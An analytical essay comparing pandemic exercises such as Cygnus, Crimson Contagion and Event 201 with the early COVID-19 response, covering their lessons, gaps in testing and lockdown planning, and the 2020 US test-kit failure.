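The Cygnus scenario began in the seventh week of the British response. The virus could infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths, and the government had ordered a vaccine that had not yet arrived. British plans divided a pandemic into detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. Cygnus dealt with treatment and escalation, so its designers had decided in advance that the virus was already widespread.

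The evaluators thought the command structures were sound. Their main finding was that British plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Under that sentence they set out 22 lessons and four broader conclusions:

1. The country needed a single account of who would do what in a pandemic.
2. The government should consider changes to the law that would relax rules in an emergency.
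3. Officials needed to understand better how the public would react.
4. Services had to be able to move staff and resources to where demand was greatest, and in some areas they could not.

The details are more useful than the headline finding, which could apply to almost any exercise with a death toll that high. The 2011 strategy referred to some plans and organisations that no longer existed or needed updating. Local officials relied on colleagues' memories of 2009, and those colleagues were leaving. Participants discussed mass burials and rules for choosing which patients the health service would treat, but they had no evidence about how the public would react.

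One detail was specific enough to count as foresight. Under a procedure called reverse triage, hospitals would free beds by moving patients into social care, which includes care homes. Local responders doubted that social care could support those patients adequately. An earlier Welsh version of Cygnus, in 2014, had also found that the capacity of adult social care was the greatest weakness. Both findings can be checked against what happened to care homes in 2020.

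### What became of the 22 lessons

In February 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May discussed pandemic influenza with a sub-committee of the National Security Council. The ministers went further than the exercise had, agreeing that the government should consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, that planners should describe pandemics with varied characteristics, and that officials should look at more radical ways to control transmission.

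The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to do the work. Its outline plan, dated April, covered hospital surges, social care, excess deaths, staff absence and a draft law, but left out all three of the ministers' ideas. Hallett calls these important omissions. By August, Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil emergencies, was warning that the health department had not committed enough people to the work. The sub-committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union under Operation Yellowhammer.

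The UK Government (2023) counted eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress, in a tally that Hallett dates to June 2020. The Inquiry's statement that 14 of the 22 remained incomplete comes from this tally. The government's public account was more positive. It released the exercise report in October 2020 with *UK pandemic preparedness* (UK Government, 2020), and an annex, the UK Government's *About Exercise Cygnus*, states that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and taken action on every one. Both accounts can be true, because the government could have acted on a recommendation without completing it.

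The tally is a rough measure that can understate or overstate progress. Officials listed the strategy for antiviral drugs as ongoing partly because they kept it under permanent review, so they could hardly ever have marked it complete. But they marked the work on hospital surges and on choosing which patients to treat as complete when it consisted of two unpublished briefing papers and the health service was still writing the detailed guidance its staff would use.

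Some of the work proved useful during COVID-19. The draft influenza law became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, and an ethics committee set up after Cygnus advised the government. It's less clear how much better Britain would have done if it had fully acted on all 22 lessons. More capacity in social care would surely have helped. But the lessons came from an exercise whose scenario began after containment had failed, and none of its four broad conclusions was about stopping a virus from spreading.

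### What the exercises left out

No exercise in any of the four British nations tested a national epidemic of a new disease other than influenza. Hallett points out that, as a result, nobody practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdown. Alice covered contact tracing and isolation for an outbreak of 50 cases. In Cygnus the numbers were large enough, but it was too late to trace contacts. Public Health England ran both exercises within a year, and Hallett found that nobody there or in the health department had put the two together, which would have meant considering an Alice virus that spread like the Cygnus one.

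The same gap appeared in the organisations that would have to respond. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that its plans had never included mass testing. When the agency called an outbreak of a dangerous new disease "large scale", it meant a few hundred cases. Officials had started to study how East Asian countries managed quarantine, but the health department put the project on hold in 2016 to save effort. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said the Treasury had not planned for people staying at home for months, because nobody thought such a policy was possible before China tried it. The government had to improvise its lockdown in March 2020.

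Hancock told the Inquiry that preparing for influenza had been a smaller mistake than the "flawed doctrine" under which the state planned to deal with mass death instead of preventing it. Hancock had been health secretary for about 18 months before the pandemic and had an interest in blaming a document from 2011. Still, the records support much of his argument. An influenza scenario in which officials tried hard to stop the virus would have made them think about testing, isolation and borders, and much of that thinking would have carried over to a coronavirus. Whitty "half" agreed. He accepted that planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

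Local government was also too little involved. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the groups in which councils and emergency services plan together, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association did not learn of Alice until 2022, and its chief executive said knowing about the quarantine debate would have changed local planning.

Another of Hallett's criticisms, that the exercises overlooked the particular needs of vulnerable people, is a little too sweeping. Two experts on health inequality found no mention of those needs in papers from 12 exercises, including Alice, but the Alice players had discussed pregnant women and dialysis patients. The criticism holds better for poverty, ethnicity and disability.

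Hallett recommended a national exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves. The government has since held Exercise Pegasus, which a health minister described in Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* as the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

### The "black swan" dispute

Officials offered three main defences. Hammond said that no government could plan for everything, and that her secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Officials also said that the British approach was to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. The point about capacity is fair, but one more scenario would have filled the most important gap. The Robert Koch Institute and its partners had written one about a coronavirus pandemic for the German government in 2012.

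The second defence was that experts across the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest threat. Hallett accepts this and thinks it is still true. She also accepts that it was rational to include both an influenza pandemic and a small outbreak like SARS in the risk assessment. She objects that officials treated these two as the only possibilities worth planning for.

The third defence was Brexit. Yellowhammer, the preparation for a no-deal exit, undoubtedly took people away from pandemic work in all four nations. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that it had also left the government "match fit", with about 15,000 extra staff who could move to the pandemic response. Other witnesses pointed to larger stocks of medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Hallett replied that the readiness board would have missed its 2018 deadline with or without Brexit,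 and that officials had set work aside for at least 32 other emergencies since 2009. The timing also counts against this defence, because the board had dropped the ministers' more radical ideas by April 2017, well before no-deal preparations stopped its meetings.

Several government departments went further and called COVID-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this outright. In her view, a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable because SARS and MERS had both appeared within the previous two decades. In 2018 the WHO had put both on its list of diseases in urgent need of research, along with "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that could cause the next pandemic.

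Her argument is the stronger one, although "foreseeable" can suggest more than the evidence supports. Experts had described this kind of event in print, in Germany and in the American SPARS scenario, but that does not mean anyone knew how likely it was. SARS and MERS had also given some grounds for reassurance, since neither had become a pandemic. The British planners were wrong to treat the size of those outbreaks as a guide to the worst a new coronavirus could do. They could have added a scenario in which a virus like SARS spread as easily as influenza, without forecasting when or whether one would appear.

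## Crimson Contagion and Event 201, 2019

On 18 October 2019, fifteen people in a New York hotel took part in Event 201, an exercise about a relative of SARS that spreads about as easily as influenza. British planners had never written such a scenario. Two months earlier, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had held Crimson Contagion, a far larger exercise about influenza. Event 201 became famous for its coronavirus, but Crimson Contagion is better evidence of how the American government would handle a pandemic, because officials took part from their own command centres and had to work with their real laws, budgets and computers.

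| | Crimson Contagion | Event 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of exercise | Functional, four days | Tabletop, three and a half hours |
| Players | Federal, state and local officials, hospitals, companies | 15 leaders from business, government and public health |
| Virus | H7N9 influenza from China | New coronavirus from Brazilian pig farms |
| Share who die | About 0.5% of those who fall ill | 7% of those infected |
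| Vaccine | Old stockpile that matches poorly; a new one in development | None in the first year |
| Deaths | 586,000 in the United States | 65 million worldwide after 18 months |

### The Crimson Contagion scenario

The Crimson Contagion functional exercise, held from 13 to 16 August 2019, was the last of four related events. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the earlier three as a tabletop exercise for the department's staff in January, another in Chicago in April, and a seminar for federal agencies in May. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part in the August exercise, along with 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. Over 35 operations centres opened for it. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official in charge of emergency preparedness, directed the exercise.

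In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9, a bird flu, and carry it home on flights from Lhasa through other Chinese cities. The first American case appears in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later, after the WHO had declared a pandemic and the virus had reached cities across the United States. The government held H7N9 vaccines that did not match the new strain, and had decided to use them as a first dose to prime people's immune systems.

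Crimson Contagion began on day 47 of its scenario, which is in the seventh week, and the British exercise Cygnus also began in the seventh week. The largest influenza exercise of the decade in each country therefore skipped the period when a government might still try to contain an outbreak.

The players received a forecast of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospitalisations and 586,000 deaths in the United States. They were also told of a 90% chance that the pandemic would be of very high severity. That probability was part of the fictional scenario, not an HHS estimate of the odds of a real pandemic. The forecast implies that about a third of Americans would fall ill, and that of those who fell ill, 7% would go to hospital and about 0.5% would die. The British worst case for influenza had about seven times as many deaths per head of population.

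### Authority and money

American plans made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic, with FEMA coordinating support, but HHS found that it had no good way to lead. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department other than Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, to lead the response to an unusual threat, but gave that department no way to assign tasks to others or pay for their work. A 2003 directive put the secretary of homeland security in charge of domestic incidents. Officials elsewhere in the government did not know whether FEMA or HHS would give them instructions.

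The confusion had practical effects within two days. HHS sent the White House a briefing on the first day, as agreed beforehand. On the second day FEMA sent its own, with some different information, and senior officials did not know which to use. The two agencies also tracked requests in separate computer systems that could not exchange data, so staff retyped requests and answers from one system into the other. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed the software problem.

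Money was a more basic problem. Making the vaccine would cost $6.2 billion, and HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccine and other medical supplies. Congress had rarely put money into the fund it had created for public health emergencies. If HHS asked for a special appropriation, the money could take two months or more to arrive, and meanwhile other countries would buy up the masks and drugs.

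FEMA had a large disaster fund, but the players doubted that they could use it. The president opens the fund by making a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law. The Act's definition of a "major disaster" does not explicitly mention pandemics. Its definition of an "emergency" is broader, but presidents had declared emergencies over a disease only in 2000, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey. Each state's governor would normally have to request a declaration separately. HHS thought the fund probably could not pay for vaccines even with a declaration.

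The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government direct private industry in the interest of national defence. The players were also unsure whether it allowed officials to make companies produce vaccines and medical supplies in a pandemic. The after-action report does not fully resolve this. One passage counts responding to an influenza pandemic as national defence under the Act, but a later one calls the Act's use uncertain because the definition does not explicitly include health care resources.

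These findings all name particular laws and institutions, which makes them far more useful than a general complaint about coordination. But officials already knew about the problem and had not fixed it. HHS had designed the whole series to examine what happens when FEMA is not in charge, and Kadlec wrote that the August exercise had "confirmed" the gaps. HHS also wrote the report on its own exercise, and some of its main recommendations would have given it more power and money, including a $10 billion contingency fund for medical supplies. That interest does not make the findings wrong, since anyone can check them against the laws.

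### Supplies, schools and working from home

HHS concluded that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough vaccines, drugs, protective equipment, needles, syringes and N95 masks, which filter out fine particles. Imports would not fill the gap because world production would also fall short, and countries would keep supplies for their own people. Two months later, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for preparedness.

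Some requests from the players show what those shortages would mean. Arizona asked for guidance on moving the dead in refrigerated lorries, and a non-profit medical centre asked about the rules on using expired respirators. Federal officials advised hospitals on how to use less protective equipment and reuse some of it.

The system for sharing scarce equipment also worked badly. One state expected a sharp rise in cases and asked for all the ventilators and vaccine doses it believed the government had set aside for it. HHS refused after making its own assessment, a step the state had not known about. Other requests received no acknowledgement, so states sent them again and added to the backlog. Federal officials wanted a live count of ventilators in use, which some states did not keep.

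Diagnostic tests appear in the report mainly as another scarce item that HHS might fail to buy in time. None of the findings concerns whether the tests would work or whether laboratories could run enough of them. This fits the complaint that testing was neglected, made by Kelly Wroblewski, whose association of public health laboratories took part in Crimson Contagion. The designers also started the exercise on day 47, after the weeks in which laboratories would have had to get a new test working.

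School closures caused more trouble than the states had expected. Before the exercise began, the CDC had recommended that schools in affected areas delay opening for two weeks, and during the exercise it extended the delay to six. In many places local officials and school districts make that decision, so some schools closed while others stayed open, which caused confusion. Chicago's health department roughly estimated that closures would cost the city $40 million a week, or $240 million over six weeks. State officials also pointed out that some children get their only hot meals at school. They became less willing to follow the CDC's advice unless they knew that federal emergency money was coming.

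The finding on school closures is stronger evidence of foresight than the findings on authority, because the players learned something during the exercise. HHS recorded that several states realised closing schools was much more complex than they had thought. The finding also concerns how people would respond to a policy, which a planner can easily miss when reading a list of recommended measures.

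Working from home went well at the top of government but badly lower down. On the third day, 24 of the 29 federal departments and agencies invited to a White House meeting joined it online, without significant technical problems. Elsewhere, agencies had too few laptops and too little internet capacity, and their secure networks could only handle a limited number of people at once. Few staff had trained for remote work. Managers struggled to decide whose jobs were essential because their emergency plans assumed a short disruption, whereas a pandemic could last a year or more.

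Crisis standards of care are rules hospitals use for treating patients when there are not enough staff or machines for everyone. Some states had detailed rules, while others had none. On the first day of the exercise, federal staff in New England asked HHS, on behalf of the states there, how to put such rules into effect. HHS had not answered when the exercise ended.

The exercise itself caused some of the confusion. HHS acknowledged that in a real pandemic officials would probably have settled the purpose of most conference calls by day 47, and that the CDC had not used all of its usual systems for sharing information. These caveats weaken the findings about missing information, but not those about the shortage of factories and the wording of the Stafford Act, which did not depend on how the organisers ran the exercise.

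The report is unusually valuable because officials could not have chosen its main findings with COVID-19 in mind. Kadlec's covering message, which summarizes those findings, is dated 9 December 2019, about three weeks before China reported the cluster in Wuhan. But hardly anyone outside government could have learned from the report at the time. Its handling instructions required recipients to lock up unattended copies, and HHS released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request.

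### The Event 201 scenario

Event 201 had a much more public purpose. In *Players for Event 201, a Pandemic Exercise, Include Global Business Leaders*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described it as the first of its exercises to focus on the threat to the world economy. The players therefore included Lufthansa's pandemic coordinator, a representative of Singapore's central bank, and executives from Marriott, Johnson & Johnson and the public relations firm Edelman. They sat with George Gao, who led China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Stephen Redd, who had led the American CDC's response to the 2009 pandemic. Nearly 130 invited guests watched, and others followed online.

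The designers called their disease CAPS, for Coronavirus Acute Pulmonary Syndrome. The virus passes from fruit bats to pigs, and then to farmers in Brazil. It spreads slowly at first, then faster in health care settings, and then very rapidly in the crowded, poor districts of South American megacities. Air travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. Some countries control it for a time, but travellers keep reintroducing it, and eventually no country can control it.

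*CAPS*, by Adalja and Warmbrod, gives the virus an average R0 of 1.74 and an incubation period of five to seven days. Half of patients need hospital care, many of them intensive care, and the overall fatality rate is 7%. The designers modelled the disease largely on SARS but made people with mild symptoms more likely to spread it. Clade X had used the same idea the year before.

No vaccine could arrive in the first year, and the one useful drug could help patients but did little to slow the spread. Cases doubled every week in the early months. The scenario ended at 18 months, with 65 million people dead. By then the pandemic was slowing because fewer people were left to infect. It would continue until there was a vaccine or until 80 to 90% of the world's population had been exposed, and would probably then become a common childhood disease.

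*The JHCHS #Event201 (Fictional) CAPS Pandemic Scenario* (2019), a blog post from 20 October, reproduces the scenario and the main figures for the virus, which is good evidence that the hosts did not adjust this story after COVID-19 appeared. The blogger also noticed how far the scenario departed from existing plans. Nearly all American states' pandemic plans assumed a fatality rate below 2%, effective drugs, and a vaccine after about six months.

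### Checking the 65 million deaths

If 7% of infected people die, the scenario's 65 million deaths imply about 930 million cases (65 million ÷ 0.07), or roughly 12% of the 7.7 billion people then alive. That share looks far too small for the virus to be running out of people to infect. At the scenario's R0 of 1.74, an epidemic keeps growing until about 43% of the population is immune (1 − 1/1.74). With only 12% immune, each case would still infect about 1.5 others.

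Uncounted infections can't be the explanation in Event 201. In a real epidemic, many infected people never enter the statistics, so 930 million cases could mean several billion infections. But in the model that Rivers described, the 7% fatality rate already includes mild infections. The exercise's case counts left out the mild half, so 65 million deaths, at a 14% fatality rate among severe cases, would correspond to about 460 million reported cases. Adding the mild half brings the total to about 930 million.

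A better explanation is that the model covered only cities. According to Rivers, the modellers introduced one to four cases into each of 300 of the world's largest cities and ran the epidemic separately in each, with an R0 between 1.1 and 2.6. The exercise reported numbers only for those cities and 300 American ones. 930 million infections would reach the 43% mark if the modelled cities had no more than about 2.2 billion inhabitants in total, and they almost certainly have fewer. The virus could therefore have been running short of people to infect in those cities while most of the world's population had not yet been exposed.

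On this reading the scenario is consistent, but the toll of 65 million covers only the modelled cities. The hosts don't mention that limit in their summary, although Rivers did call the reported numbers conservative. In the simplest kind of epidemic model, a virus with an R0 of 1.74 infects about 71% of a population before it dies out, if nobody changes their behaviour. With a 7% fatality rate, that would mean about 380 million deaths worldwide.

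Like the first figure, this larger one is not a forecast. Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, told Nautilus that he had reasonable confidence in the model for the first few months of the scenario, but that its errors became very large after that. The 65 million deaths come from the end of the scenario, where the model was least reliable.

### Four discussions

The organisers divided the morning into discussions of medical supplies, travel and trade, finance, and communication. Prerecorded news broadcasts and live briefings introduced the problems. The players could not change the course of the pandemic, so they could only argue about what governments and companies should do.

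The first discussion concerned a drug shortage. *Medical Countermeasures* (Hosangadi, 2019) describes a fictional HIV drug called extranavir that also works against CAPS. About a million people take it every day. If all of them switched to other HIV drugs, existing supplies could treat up to 26 million CAPS patients. Manufacturers might double production to 52 million courses a year, but would probably need a year to do it. The scenario ends with some 460 million severe cases, so the initial supply would cover about one in eighteen. No central system existed for distributing medicines on that scale, so the players had to consider who would decide where the drug went.

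Hosangadi judged that a CAPS vaccine would probably take years and was unlikely to arrive in time to control the pandemic. No vaccine against SARS or MERS had got beyond clinical trials, and some experiments suggested that protection might not last or that a vaccine could make the disease worse. The designers used this judgement about real science in a fictional story, so it is one of the few parts of Event 201 that could be proved wrong.

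When the players in Event 201 discussed travel and trade, they returned to the question that had divided the players and the president in Clade X. A reporter for Axios who watched the exercise recalled that governments "agonized" over whether to ban public gatherings and block travel from infected areas. In the scenario, attempts to control the disease did as much damage to the economy as the disease itself. The reporter wrote this in March 2020 and may have best remembered the moments that resembled the news.

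For the finance discussion, *Finance in a Pandemic* (Bruns, 2019) compared the money available with the money needed. The World Bank had a pandemic fund, but had already spent its $50 million in cash on Ebola. The fund also had an insurance scheme based on bonds, whose investors would lose money if a pandemic met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, payment required at least 250 deaths, an outbreak lasting at least 12 weeks, a rising number of new cases, and at least 20 deaths in a second country. The scheme could then pay at most $132.5 million, because only influenza qualified for a full payout.

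In the scenario, poorer countries' health systems need a $400 billion bailout. Bruns started from the combined economies of low- and middle-income countries other than China, India and Russia, about $14 trillion a year. These countries typically spent about 5% of that, or $700 billion, on health care, and the designers assumed they would need slightly more than half this amount. As a rough check, the designers compared CAPS with the West African Ebola epidemic, for which donors had paid out about $6 billion. They expected CAPS to cost around a hundred times as much, or $600 billion.

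The World Bank's insurance would therefore have covered about one three-thousandth of the need. The designers assumed a very generous response, with governments redirecting $80 billion, or 40% of their annual foreign aid, and charities giving another $20 billion. Even this left three quarters of the need unmet. The $400 billion was only for health systems in poorer countries, so it excluded lost wages, failing companies and the cost of the pandemic in rich countries.

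The last discussion dealt with false information, a subject that participants in Clade X thought their exercise had neglected. Trotochaud and Hosangadi (2019), in *Communication in a Pandemic*, separate misinformation, which is simply wrong, from disinformation, which people spread on purpose. More than 50 countries had taken action against false information, from teaching people to judge what they read to jailing them for their posts. Some governments had shut down the internet. According to one estimate, about 16,000 hours of shutdowns had cost India around $3 billion. Trotochaud and Hosangadi warn that the lack of good remedies could push governments towards "potentially draconian methods".

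Event 201's designers deserve most of the credit that Nautilus later gave the 15 players for accurately predicting overwhelmed hospitals, broken supply lines and economic collapse. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had, by its own account, "carefully designed" these issues into the story before the players arrived. Event 201 is therefore good evidence of what a group of specialists thought a coronavirus pandemic could do, but weaker evidence of how leaders would behave in one.

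### The recommendations

The three hosts jointly made seven recommendations, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sets out. They wanted governments to agree in advance how they would use companies' logistics and communications in a crisis, and companies to press for more spending on preparedness. They called on the WHO and its partners to build up international stockpiles, because countries might refuse to share scarce supplies. They also wanted governments to pay for faster development and manufacture of vaccines, drugs and tests, and development banks and other funders to offer more money with fewer restrictions.

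The hosts recommended keeping travel and trade going, even in a severe pandemic. They feared that governments would overreact, and cited border restrictions, cancelled flights and the closure of businesses that serve customers in person among past overreactions. They expected much of the economic harm to come from "counterproductive behavior" by individuals, companies and countries. The recommendation makes sense for a meeting about the economy, but less sense for a scenario in which the virus kills 7% of the people it infects, because many customers would stay away from shops whether or not the government closed them.

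The hosts wanted officials to counter false information by flooding the media with accurate messages, and they wanted media companies to make sure that false ones "are suppressed". They did not explain who would decide which messages were false, or what to do if the authorities turned out to be wrong. This omission is hard to excuse because their own briefing had warned about the harms of censorship.

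Nearly all of the seven recommendations involve cooperation between governments and business. The hosts had set out to show where such cooperation would be necessary, and had chosen players from both. None of the recommendations covers contact tracing, quarantine or the capacity of local health departments, which are part of the "middle game" that Jeremy Konyndyk thought biosecurity experts neglected.

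### The coronavirus exercise at CSIS

CSIS, the Washington think tank that had rerun Clade X in January, also held a coronavirus exercise in October, the same month as Event 201. It brought about 20 specialists in health, security, emergency response and economics to its offices to discuss a new and highly transmissible coronavirus. Samuel Brannen and Kathleen Hicks, who convened the meeting, described it in Politico in March 2020. COVID-19 was already spreading around the world by then, so the lessons they chose are weaker evidence of foresight than the HHS findings from December. The exercise does show that a second group, with a background in national security, considered a coronavirus worth preparing for. A separate CSIS report from 2019, quoted by Axios, described a cycle of "crisis and complacency" in the response to public health disasters.

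## The first months of COVID-19 beside the exercises, January to autumn 2020

The CDC confirmed the first American case of COVID-19, in Washington State, on 20 January 2020. By the end of June there were about 10 million known infections and half a million deaths worldwide, according to *How the Pandemic Defeated America* (2020). The fictional virus in the Clade X exercise had caused a similar number of cases after five months, 8.7 million, but 3.1 million deaths. Officials in 2020 therefore had to decide how much disruption to accept for a disease much milder than most they had rehearsed.

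### Problems the exercises had largely covered

In late January the American government's only public measure was to screen travellers from China for symptoms at a few airports, according to Nature's review of two decades of exercises, which Scientific American reprinted in August 2020. The players in Clade X had heard why such screening would miss infected people. From 2 February the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, but citizens and permanent residents could still return. Restrictions on travel from Europe came only in mid-March, when the virus was already spreading in the United States.

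Genetic studies later traced most of New York's early outbreak to Europe. This supports Julie Gerberding's objection in Clade X that blocking one route achieves little while people can travel through a hub elsewhere. But Gerberding had also called travel bans ineffective in general, and the hosts of Event 201 wanted borders kept open even in a severe pandemic. They were too quick to assume that every ban would fail. New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners in March and contained the virus.

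The exercises' clearest success was in predicting shortages of protective equipment. On 3 March the WHO estimated that the world's response would need 89 million medical masks a month, and said the price of surgical masks had already risen sixfold. HHS had described the causes after Crimson Contagion: most of the supplies came from overseas, other countries would be buying them too, and American money would arrive late. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued emergency authorisations for N95 masks and ventilators.

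Hospitals did fill up, first in northern Italy and then in New York, but they could handle more than the exercises had assumed. The slides from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security show many American hospitals failing when the country has 57,517 known cases of Clade X. By early August 2020 the United States had more than 4 million known cases of COVID-19, about 70 times as many, and although some hospitals had been overwhelmed, the system as a whole had not collapsed. Much of the difference comes from the designers' assumptions that most confirmed Clade X patients would need intensive care and that a hospital could handle only one or two of them at a time. Eric Toner, who designed Clade X and directed Event 201, said in April 2020 that hospitals had added more capacity than the team had envisioned.

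Federal and state leaders quarrelled in 2020, as they had in almost every American exercise. In Dark Winter and Clade X the players argued over whether Washington should take control of the National Guard or of a quarantine, whereas governors in 2020 more often complained that Washington was doing too little. On 16 March President Trump told them to try to get respirators and ventilators themselves, and states ended up bidding against one another. Crimson Contagion came closer to the events of 2020, because in that exercise HHS turned down at least one state's request for ventilators.

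False information also spread widely, as the designers of SPARS and Event 201 had expected. In Axios' *What pandemic prep experts have learned from this coronavirus so far*, Tara Sell, who led Event 201 with Toner, said one cause was that authorities were giving out different messages and people trusted the government less, making it easier for misinformation to spread. SouthGATV's *Experts predicted a coronavirus pandemic years ago* discussed the lessons of SPARS alongside the Trump administration's contradictory public health messages. Event 201's hosts had recommended that officials flood the media with accurate information, and Sell repeated the advice in April, though it works only if officials agree on what is accurate and are willing to say it.

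### The American test kits

Public health laboratories must check that a new test gives correct results on control samples before they use it on patients. The CDC began sending them kits on 6 February. Three days later Kelly Wroblewski, whose association represents the laboratories, woke to many emails saying that the kits did not work. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, gives the main dates in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022).

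| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the CDC's test, a day after receiving the full application |
| 10 February | The CDC tells the FDA that ten laboratories have problems with one component |
| 12 February | The number rises to 26 |
| 21 February | The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
| 24 February | The laboratories' association asks the FDA to let some members use their own tests |
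| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories leave out the component that most often failed |
| 29 February | The FDA authorises New York State's test and lets qualified laboratories start testing before it has reviewed their tests |

For 25 days, the CDC's test was the only one authorised in the United States, and most public health laboratories could not use it. The test worked without the component that failed most often, which the CDC had included to detect related viruses in case the new one mutated.

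The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) explains why the kits were faulty. The CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year. The laboratory was not set up to manufacture test kits and had no written procedures for doing so. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more staff but got about 13, some of them part-time. CDC employees remembered the scientist pleading with other parts of the agency for help.

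The scientists also needed viral material to check that the test worked. Outside companies said they could not start making it for at least two weeks, so the team pressed another CDC laboratory to make it. That laboratory was already making the test's chemical ingredients, and it normally kept the two jobs apart because a trace of viral material in the ingredients can ruin a test. The laboratory took precautions, but the CDC then shipped the kits before finishing its quality checks.

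Contamination most likely caused the failure, though investigators never fully settled the cause. An FDA official who inspected the CDC's laboratories concluded that the design was sound and that contamination occurred during manufacturing, causing the failure. In its own analysis, the CDC could not determine whether the cause was contamination or an error in the process.

Accounts also differ on why other laboratories did not fill the gap. According to Scientific American, scientists in Washington State, New York and California were already checking alternative tests in late January, including a German one that the WHO had shared, but the FDA was not ready to authorise them and the CDC insisted on its own. The HHS Office of Inspector General gave more weight to poor communication. Many laboratories did not know that they could apply, and the FDA dealt with test developers rather than the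 laboratories using the tests, so it learned from the news media how few were testing. The Inspector General's office relied on the FDA's information without checking it independently, which is a reason not to dismiss the laboratories' version. Of the 226 private developers who told the office that they had tried to get material for checking their tests, 173 had at least some difficulty.

Once the FDA relaxed its rules, the supply of tests grew quickly. Manufacturers released more than a million tests under the CDC's authorisation in the first week of March and more than 10 million in the third. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had told the FDA that they would start testing before it reviewed their tests. But the country had already lost most of February, when it might still have found and isolated many of its first cases.

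### Whether anyone had foreseen a shortage of tests

Exercises before 2020 had raised problems with diagnostic tests, so Scientific American is wrong, taken literally, to list the shortage of tests among the problems that the scenarios did not anticipate. After Crimson Contagion, HHS named diagnostics among the scarce goods that other countries might buy first, and suggested making more of them in the United States. In Clade X, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran in 2018, the players had to decide about travel bans and quarantines without a rapid test. The magazine itself describes another exercise, held at Davos in January 2017, that pointed to the need for better coordination of global supplies, including diagnostic tests.

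But these exercises treated tests as another product that might run short. None of their published findings deals with a first test that fails while the rules prevent laboratories from using other tests. In Clade X, the CDC has a working test within four weeks of the first illness. Experts outside the exercises made the same assumption. The Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first for preparedness, praised its laboratory networks and its "extensive commercial market" for tests. Trump held up a copy of the ranking at a White House briefing on 27 February, six days after the FDA learned that only seven public health laboratories were using the CDC's test.

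Crimson Contagion started too late in its outbreak for players to have much chance of finding the test-kit failure. They began 47 days after the first American case. Counting from 20 January, the same point in 2020 was 7 March, a week after the FDA had let other laboratories begin testing, so the whole failure would have been over before the exercise started.

The designers of the exercises knew that testing mattered. On 26 January, 11 days before the CDC shipped its first test kits, Tom Inglesby, who had helped lead Dark Winter and Clade X, listed on Twitter what the United States needed, including "very high numbers of reliable diagnostic tests". But they had not made anyone practise producing such a test, which would have meant giving a real laboratory an unfamiliar virus and a deadline.

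### Spread without symptoms, and masks

Clade X gave the most useful warning about hidden spread, because half of its patients were only mildly ill but still contagious. Event 201 used the same idea with a disease closer to SARS. COVID-19 was harder to control than either scenario suggested, because people could pass it on before they felt ill or without ever feeling ill. Scientific American says that half of those infected in Clade X had "few or no symptoms", but the exercise's slides refer only to mild illness, so Clade X resembled COVID-19 less closely than the article implies.

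The players in Clade X learned the facts about their virus much sooner than real officials did. In the first briefing, four weeks into the outbreak, they heard how many people each patient infected, how long incubation lasted and roughly what share of patients died. Sell told Axios in April 2020 that uncertainty about these facts was making decisions very hard. Designers have to supply some facts so that players have something to discuss, but this makes an exercise poor practice for the first weeks of a real outbreak.

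The CDC initially told healthy people that they did not need masks. On 3 April, more than ten weeks after the first American case, it advised everyone to wear cloth face coverings in public places where it was hard to keep apart, partly because people without symptoms could transmit the virus. The WHO waited until June to advise governments to encourage masks for the general public where the virus was widespread.

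Masks appeared in the exercises almost entirely as scarce equipment. In Clade X, public demand for surgical masks and respirators surges, and several states send the National Guard to protect pharmacies and hospitals. Crimson Contagion's players worried about having enough N95s for health workers. Stern, looking back almost three years into the pandemic, concluded that the exercises had underestimated both the importance of mask policies and the political backlash against them. The shortage, which the exercises had foreseen, helped create the policy problem. Officials who feared hospitals would run out of masks asked the public not to buy them, then had to ask people to cover their faces a few weeks later.

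### Lockdown

China closed off Wuhan on 23 January, Italy extended its lockdown to the whole country in the second week of March, and Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. None of the British exercises had covered such an order. Hallett calls the British order "hitherto unimaginable" and says the government "virtually abandoned" its 2011 influenza strategy as soon as it faced a real pandemic.

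Together, Clade X and Crimson Contagion had covered many of the separate measures, such as working from home, closing schools and cancelling public gatherings. In September 2019, six months before Illinois closed its schools, the Chicago Department of Public Health (2019) listed the discussion of distancing and school closures among Crimson Contagion's ten main successes.

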